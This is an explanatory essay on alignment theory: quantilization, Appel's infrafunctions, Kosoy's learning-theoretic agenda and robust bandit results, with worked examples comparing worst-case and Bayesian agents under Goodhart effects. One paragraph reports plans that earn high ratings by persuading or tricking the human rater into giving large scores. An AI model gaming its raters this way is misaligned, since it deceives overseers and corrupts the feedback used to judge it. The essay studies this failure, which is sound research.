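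E_{π∼γ}[−log φ(V(π) | π)] ≤ B

The quantity inside the brackets is large when the model assigned the true value a low probability. Gillen shifts this quantity so that it is never negative. By Taylor's argument, sampling from the top fraction q then raises its average by a factor of at most 1/q. The agent considers every utility function that satisfies this looser limit and picks the policy with the best worst case across them. The model's reliability therefore determines how hard the agent optimizes.

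A bound on the average gap, like Appel's, always leads to quantilization. With the surprise bound, the agent sometimes avoids the highest-rated policies because the model's estimates for them are too uncertain. Appel's quantilizer never does this because it has no information about where U is least reliable.

Gillen's agent is more pessimistic than it needs to be, because the looser limit admits every utility function that the original bound admits, and usually more. An infrafunction built directly from the original bound would give every policy a guaranteed score at least as high.

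The bounds can be loose. Gillen mentions a theoretical bound of about 16 per cent on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier whose true error was estimated at 1.8 per cent, so the bound was about nine times too high. If the agent with 100 plans overestimated its bound by the same factor, using 18 instead of 2, it would sample from the top 60 plans, and the average true value of its chosen plan would fall from 80.5 to 67.2.

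Stronger optimization also needs more data. An agent that samples from the top fraction q can lose up to ε/q. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the agent may lose at most 0.1, sampling from the top hundredth requires ε = 0.001. To be 99 per cent confident of that, designers would need about 4,600 random examples on which U made no error at all. The top millionth would take 46 million. If utility has no lower limit, no number of examples is enough, because a disaster too rare to appear in the sample could be arbitrarily bad. The commenter on Appel's post made the related point that measuring the safety of a safe agent used as ν requires running it many times, including its most dangerous behaviour.

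The labels used to measure U's error can also be wrong. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), one participant describes plans that get high ratings by using persuasive language or by tricking the rater into typing a very large number. If the same raters label the test examples, U will match their labels and the measured error will be close to zero.

An agent that knows the errors average out still needs a bound on their size. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that an optimized plan can be worse than a random one even when the ratings are unbiased. Suppose a third of the options are worth −1, a third are worth 0 and a third are worth 1. U rates the options worth 0 and 1 correctly, but it overrates half of the options worth −1 by 10 and underrates the other half by 10. The highest-rated options are all worth −1, while a random option is worth 0 on average. An agent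 using Appel's rule with the correct bound of 10/3 drops only the options that U rates at −11, and gets 0.2 on average.

Gillen conceded that the method limits what the agent can do and that people would be tempted to bypass it. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* said the method limits the damage from Goodhart effects but doesn't solve the problem. Gillen has since said that most of what he wrote before mid-2023 does not represent his current views on how difficult alignment is.

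Gillen later led a team that looked for the kind of knowledge about a utility function that would make maximizing it a mistake. Fischer and colleagues (2023) explain in *AISC team report* that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function has no need for milder optimization. It should maximize expected utility, because its estimates already allow for the chance that a highly rated option is overrated. A bound on the average error is useful when designers trust it more than the agent's probabilities for where the errors lie.

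## Why assume the worst case, and what does this add to Kosoy's research programme?

A worst-case rule gives an agent a guarantee that holds whichever utility function in its set is the true one, without requiring anyone to assign probabilities to the functions. Guarantees of this kind are a goal of Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. Most of its work on worst cases concerns agents unsure about their environment. Infrafunctions extend the same reasoning to agents unsure about their goals.

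### The learning-theoretic agenda

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, researchers could model an AI design and prove that it is aligned within the model, so they would only have to check the model's assumptions. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password.

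The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior probability, with higher probabilities for simpler ones, and maximizes expected utility. It does as well as possible on average across these environments, but may do badly in any particular one, including the one people live in. Kosoy instead wants a frequentist guarantee, meaning that the agent learns to do well in every environment that meets certain assumptions.

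The usual guarantees also need realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to do without this assumption. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. It still has a prior over these hypotheses and learns from experience, so it can learn that bridges rarely collapse and will then cross them.

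Kosoy lists five key problems with AIXI, including its need for unlimited computing power and its lack of frequentist guarantees, and puts expected utility under a separate heading, "Nonproblem". The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem counts as evidence for expected utility, but Kosoy gives more weight to the large body of successful theory built on expected utility. A useful objection would have to offer a better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve.

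Kosoy accepts infra-Bayesianism, quantilization and Nash bargaining (which maximizes the product of several expected utilities) as departures from expected utility because they came from concrete problems. But all three can be restated in the standard theory. Infra-Bayesianism is a zero-sum game against Murphy, and it covers the other two as special cases. Kosoy said Appel would soon publish an article explaining how, and Appel's post on infrafunctions came out the same month.

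The game partly answers the objection that infrafunctions violate the independence axiom. In the example with options A and B, Murphy's best strategy is to mix V1 and V2 evenly, which makes both options worth 1/2. Tossing a coin is then one of the agent's best replies, as expected utility theory requires. But always choosing A is equally good against that mixture, and the agent prefers the coin only because Murphy would switch to V2 if the agent always chose A. The agent's ranking of its own lotteries still violates independence, and someone who sees no reason to expect an opponent like Murphy can still object.

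### Kosoy's earlier work on quantilization

Five years earlier, Kosoy had treated quantilization as a game, for agents that make a series of decisions. The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent knows a reward function R, but the true reward is R minus an unknown penalty that depends on the state. The agent also knows a limit η on the expected penalty under a reference policy, such as human behaviour.

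Let ξ(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and ζ(s) the share under the reference policy. The agent maximizes

E_ξ[R] − η · max ξ(s)/ζ(s)

where the maximum is over all states. This is the quantilizer's worst-case score with states in place of options. If people spend 1 per cent of their time in some state and the agent would spend 5 per cent there, Murphy can put the whole penalty on that state and cost the agent 5η.

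Kosoy proved that a best policy doesn't have to depend on how the agent reached its current state. If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the policy can also use the same action probabilities at every step. When the agent works out these probabilities, it still has to consider what it would do in other branches, because the maximum covers every state, but after that it can just follow them.

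An algorithm can approximate the best policy in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy (2018) showed in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that an algorithm can also find the best policy exactly in polynomial time, by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem with linear constraints. This works because Murphy has only one basic strategy for each state, which is to put the whole penalty on that state.

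Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing in an MDP of this kind. Both become impractical if there are too many states, and Kosoy notes that a detailed model of the real world would have an enormous number of them. The agenda's search for more compact ways to describe environments is partly a response to this problem.

### Averaging over utility functions

A Bayesian agent gives each possible utility function a probability and chooses the action with the highest expected true value, given everything it has seen of U. If its probabilities are right, the chosen action is on average exactly as good as the agent expects. Fischer and colleagues argue that an agent with the right probabilities therefore needs no milder optimization.

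In one of their examples, some actions have much larger errors than others. A very high score is then usually a sign of a large error, so the Bayesian agent prefers actions with moderately high scores, and it does this without randomizing.

The difficulty is getting the probabilities right. An agent with mistaken probabilities maximizes an imperfect estimate of the expected true value, so Goodhart effects return at what Fischer and colleagues call a second level. Adding beliefs about how reliable the first beliefs are would only move the problem up another level.

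Suppose the agent in the earlier example of 100 plans knows that one plan is a disaster worth −100 and that U scores the others correctly, but cannot tell from U which plan is the disaster. A Bayesian agent might give each plan a 1 per cent chance of being the disaster. Plan 100 then has the highest expected value, 98, so the agent picks it. An agent using Appel's rule with ε = 2 instead samples from the top 20 plans.

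| Where the disaster is | Bayesian agent | Appel's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any plan | 98 | 88.6 |
| Always plan 100 | −100 | 80.5 |

The Bayesian agent does better if errors are scattered at random. But if whatever makes a plan disastrous also gives it a high score, the Bayesian agent's probabilities are wrong and it picks the disastrous plan every time. Appel's agent gives up 9.4 points in the first case to protect itself in the second. With better information, the Bayesian agent would beat Appel's in both cases. If it suspected plan 100 in particular, it would pick plan 99 and get 99.

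In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski doubts that averaging helps enough. An average of several slightly wrong utility functions is usually also slightly wrong, and it may fail in much the same way under strong optimization. Demski had previously claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the kind of Goodhart effect caused by random errors, but later withdrew this. Bayesian agents may be poorly calibrated if none of their hypotheses is true, and even calibrated learning offers little protection against errors about extreme options that the agent has rarely seen.

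Averaging also gives the agent only a weak reason to hedge. Suppose all the utility functions range from 0 to 1, and the true one has a probability of 40 per cent. The agent would prefer a plan that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others, which averages 0.6, to a plan with the reverse scores, which averages 0.4. By Demski's argument, the agent is guaranteed to take a function into account only if its probability is above one half.

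One commenter replied that this holds only if true utility is roughly proportional to resources. If true utility falls steeply when something important is lost, sacrificing it lowers the average more. Demski agreed that the argument needs more assumptions. Functions learned from the same data may largely agree, which would make it harder to sacrifice one for the others, but Demski doubted that this would help enough.

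A worst-case agent hedges much more strongly than a Bayesian one, because its choice gets at least the guaranteed score under every function in its set. The guarantee assumes that the true function is in the set. This is a weaker form of realizability than the Bayesian agent needs, since the set can be very large and its members need no probabilities.

The drawback is that a single function can control the agent's choice, however implausible it is. Adding a third function to V1 and V2 that gives A the value 0.01 and B the value 0 caps the agent's score at 0.01. The agent then chooses A about 99 per cent of the time to get close to that cap, and V2's expected value falls from 1/2 to about 0.01. The third function has this much influence because its values are so low, even though the choice between A and B changes its value by at most 0.01.

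An agent could also compromise between the two rules. One reader of Appel's post asked about considering only the worst 10 per cent of possible utility functions. The agent could weight the functions by its own probabilities and score each policy by its average over the worst tenth. This score is also an infrafunction, and using it is equivalent to letting Murphy change the agent's probabilities, as long as no function becomes more than ten times as likely as before.

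### Geometric averaging

Appel's answer to why an agent should assume the worst is that infrafunctions include gentler ways of combining goals, such as the geometric mean. For two non-negative utility functions, an agent using this mean calculates the expected value of each under its policy, then takes the square root of their product. Nash bargaining picks the policy with the highest such score.

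Appel proved that the geometric mean of non-negative utility functions is always an infrafunction. It belongs to a family of averages that ranges from the ordinary average to the minimum, all of which are infrafunctions. These averages differ, for example, if V1 gives A the value 3 and B the value 0, while V2 gives A 0 and B 1.

| Rule | Best probability of A | Expected V1 | Expected V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
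| Ordinary average | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The function with larger values has more influence on the ordinary average, and the one with smaller values has more influence on the minimum. Rescaling either function doesn't change which choice maximizes the geometric mean. If V1 gave A the value 30, the agent would still choose A half the time.

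By Theorem 1, the geometric mean must be the worst case over some set of utility functions, but Appel did not know which. For two functions with expected values u and v, both above zero, there is a simple answer that Appel's post does not give:

√(uv) = min over λ > 0 of (λu + v/λ)/2

The right-hand side is never smaller than the left, because (λu + v/λ)/2 − √(uv) equals (√(λu) − √(v/λ))²/2. The two sides are equal when λ = √(v/u). If exactly one of u and v is zero, Murphy can bring the score arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero, as with entropy.

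Murphy therefore chooses from the functions (λV1 + V2/λ)/2, where λ can be any positive number. The choice of λ sets the relative weight of the two goals, and doubling the weight of one halves the weight of the other. The set in Theorem 1 also contains all mixtures and limits of these functions, and every function above any of them. With more than two functions, Murphy multiplies each by a positive number, and the geometric mean of these numbers must be 1.

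This makes the worst case easier to defend. Doubling all of a utility function's values doesn't change the preferences it represents, so there is often no right way to compare the scales of two functions. An agent that uses the geometric mean is cautious about how the scales compare, but its choice still depends on where each scale has its zero. Adding 1 to both of V1's values in the table would reduce the best probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3. In Nash bargaining, zero is what each party gets if they fail to agree, but a single agent with several possible goals has no such obvious zero.

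A commenter on Appel's post had reached the same mathematics by thinking about compromise. If an agent's score is concave and the alternative scores zero, a 50 per cent chance of getting what it wants is worth at least half as much as getting it for certain. Two such agents with conflicting goals can toss a coin and each keep at least half the value of getting its way. On this reading, concavity measures how willing an agent is to compromise, and no adversary is needed.

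The commenter saw two advantages in merging goals geometrically. First, Nash bargaining only identifies the best policy, while the geometric mean scores every policy, so its result can be merged with further goals. Second, the geometric mean handles extreme utility functions better. Suppose an endless list of utility functions alternates between favouring A and B, and each function is half as likely as the one before but has values large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. Their ordinary average does not converge. The commenter sketched an argument that the geometric average still exists if one ignores its overall scale.

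### Infra-Bayesian work since 2023

Later research has mostly returned to uncertainty about the environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, sees an outcome and calculates its reward from a known function. Each of the agent's hypotheses allows a set of probability distributions for every action, and an adversary picks from the set. One example in the paper is a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but not people.

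They measured the agent's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of the best guarantee available to an agent that knew the true hypothesis. For a class of problems called robust linear bandits, they proved that regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Their method may take too long to run. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which a polynomial-time algorithm achieves the same growth rate. They also showed that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

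Both papers pursue questions from Kosoy's 2023 list of research directions. The list has no entry for infrafunctions, and Kosoy mentions quantilization only as a possible application and gives it lower priority than the foundations.

The agents in these papers also have less reason to randomize than Appel's. The adversary can respond separately to each action, so if one action guarantees 0.3 and another guarantees 0.4, an even mixture guarantees only 0.35. Random choices may help the agent learn, but they don't improve its guarantee once it knows the true hypothesis. An agent with an infrafunction benefits from randomizing because Murphy must commit to one utility function for all the options. This agent also never sees its true utility, so it can't learn from its mistakes as the agents in these papers can.

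*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian RL agent, for simple problems in which the state never changes. In the most informative experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of giving a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with an estimate of the probability that they were in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not use one. The table shows results for agents that always chose the arm they rated highest.

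| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, estimate of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right estimate and far better than one with a badly wrong estimate. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 99 times that of the Bayesian agent. Each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so an agent that chose it 100 times in a row would have a regret of 40. The infra-Bayesian agent never became confident enough to take the better arm regularly.

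This experiment does not test uncertainty about goals, because the agent knows how to value every outcome and is unsure only about which outcomes the arms produce. In another experiment, on Newcomb's problem, the agent chose the best policy for each level of the predictor's accuracy, but it again knew the rewards.

Nobody appears to have built on infrafunctions since Appel's post. Three web searches for the term and a search of preprints on infra-Bayesianism found no later use. Appel's profile page, under the name Diffractor, lists series of posts on bargaining and decision theory but none on infrafunctions. Kosoy publishes many short informal notes, which these searches may have missed.
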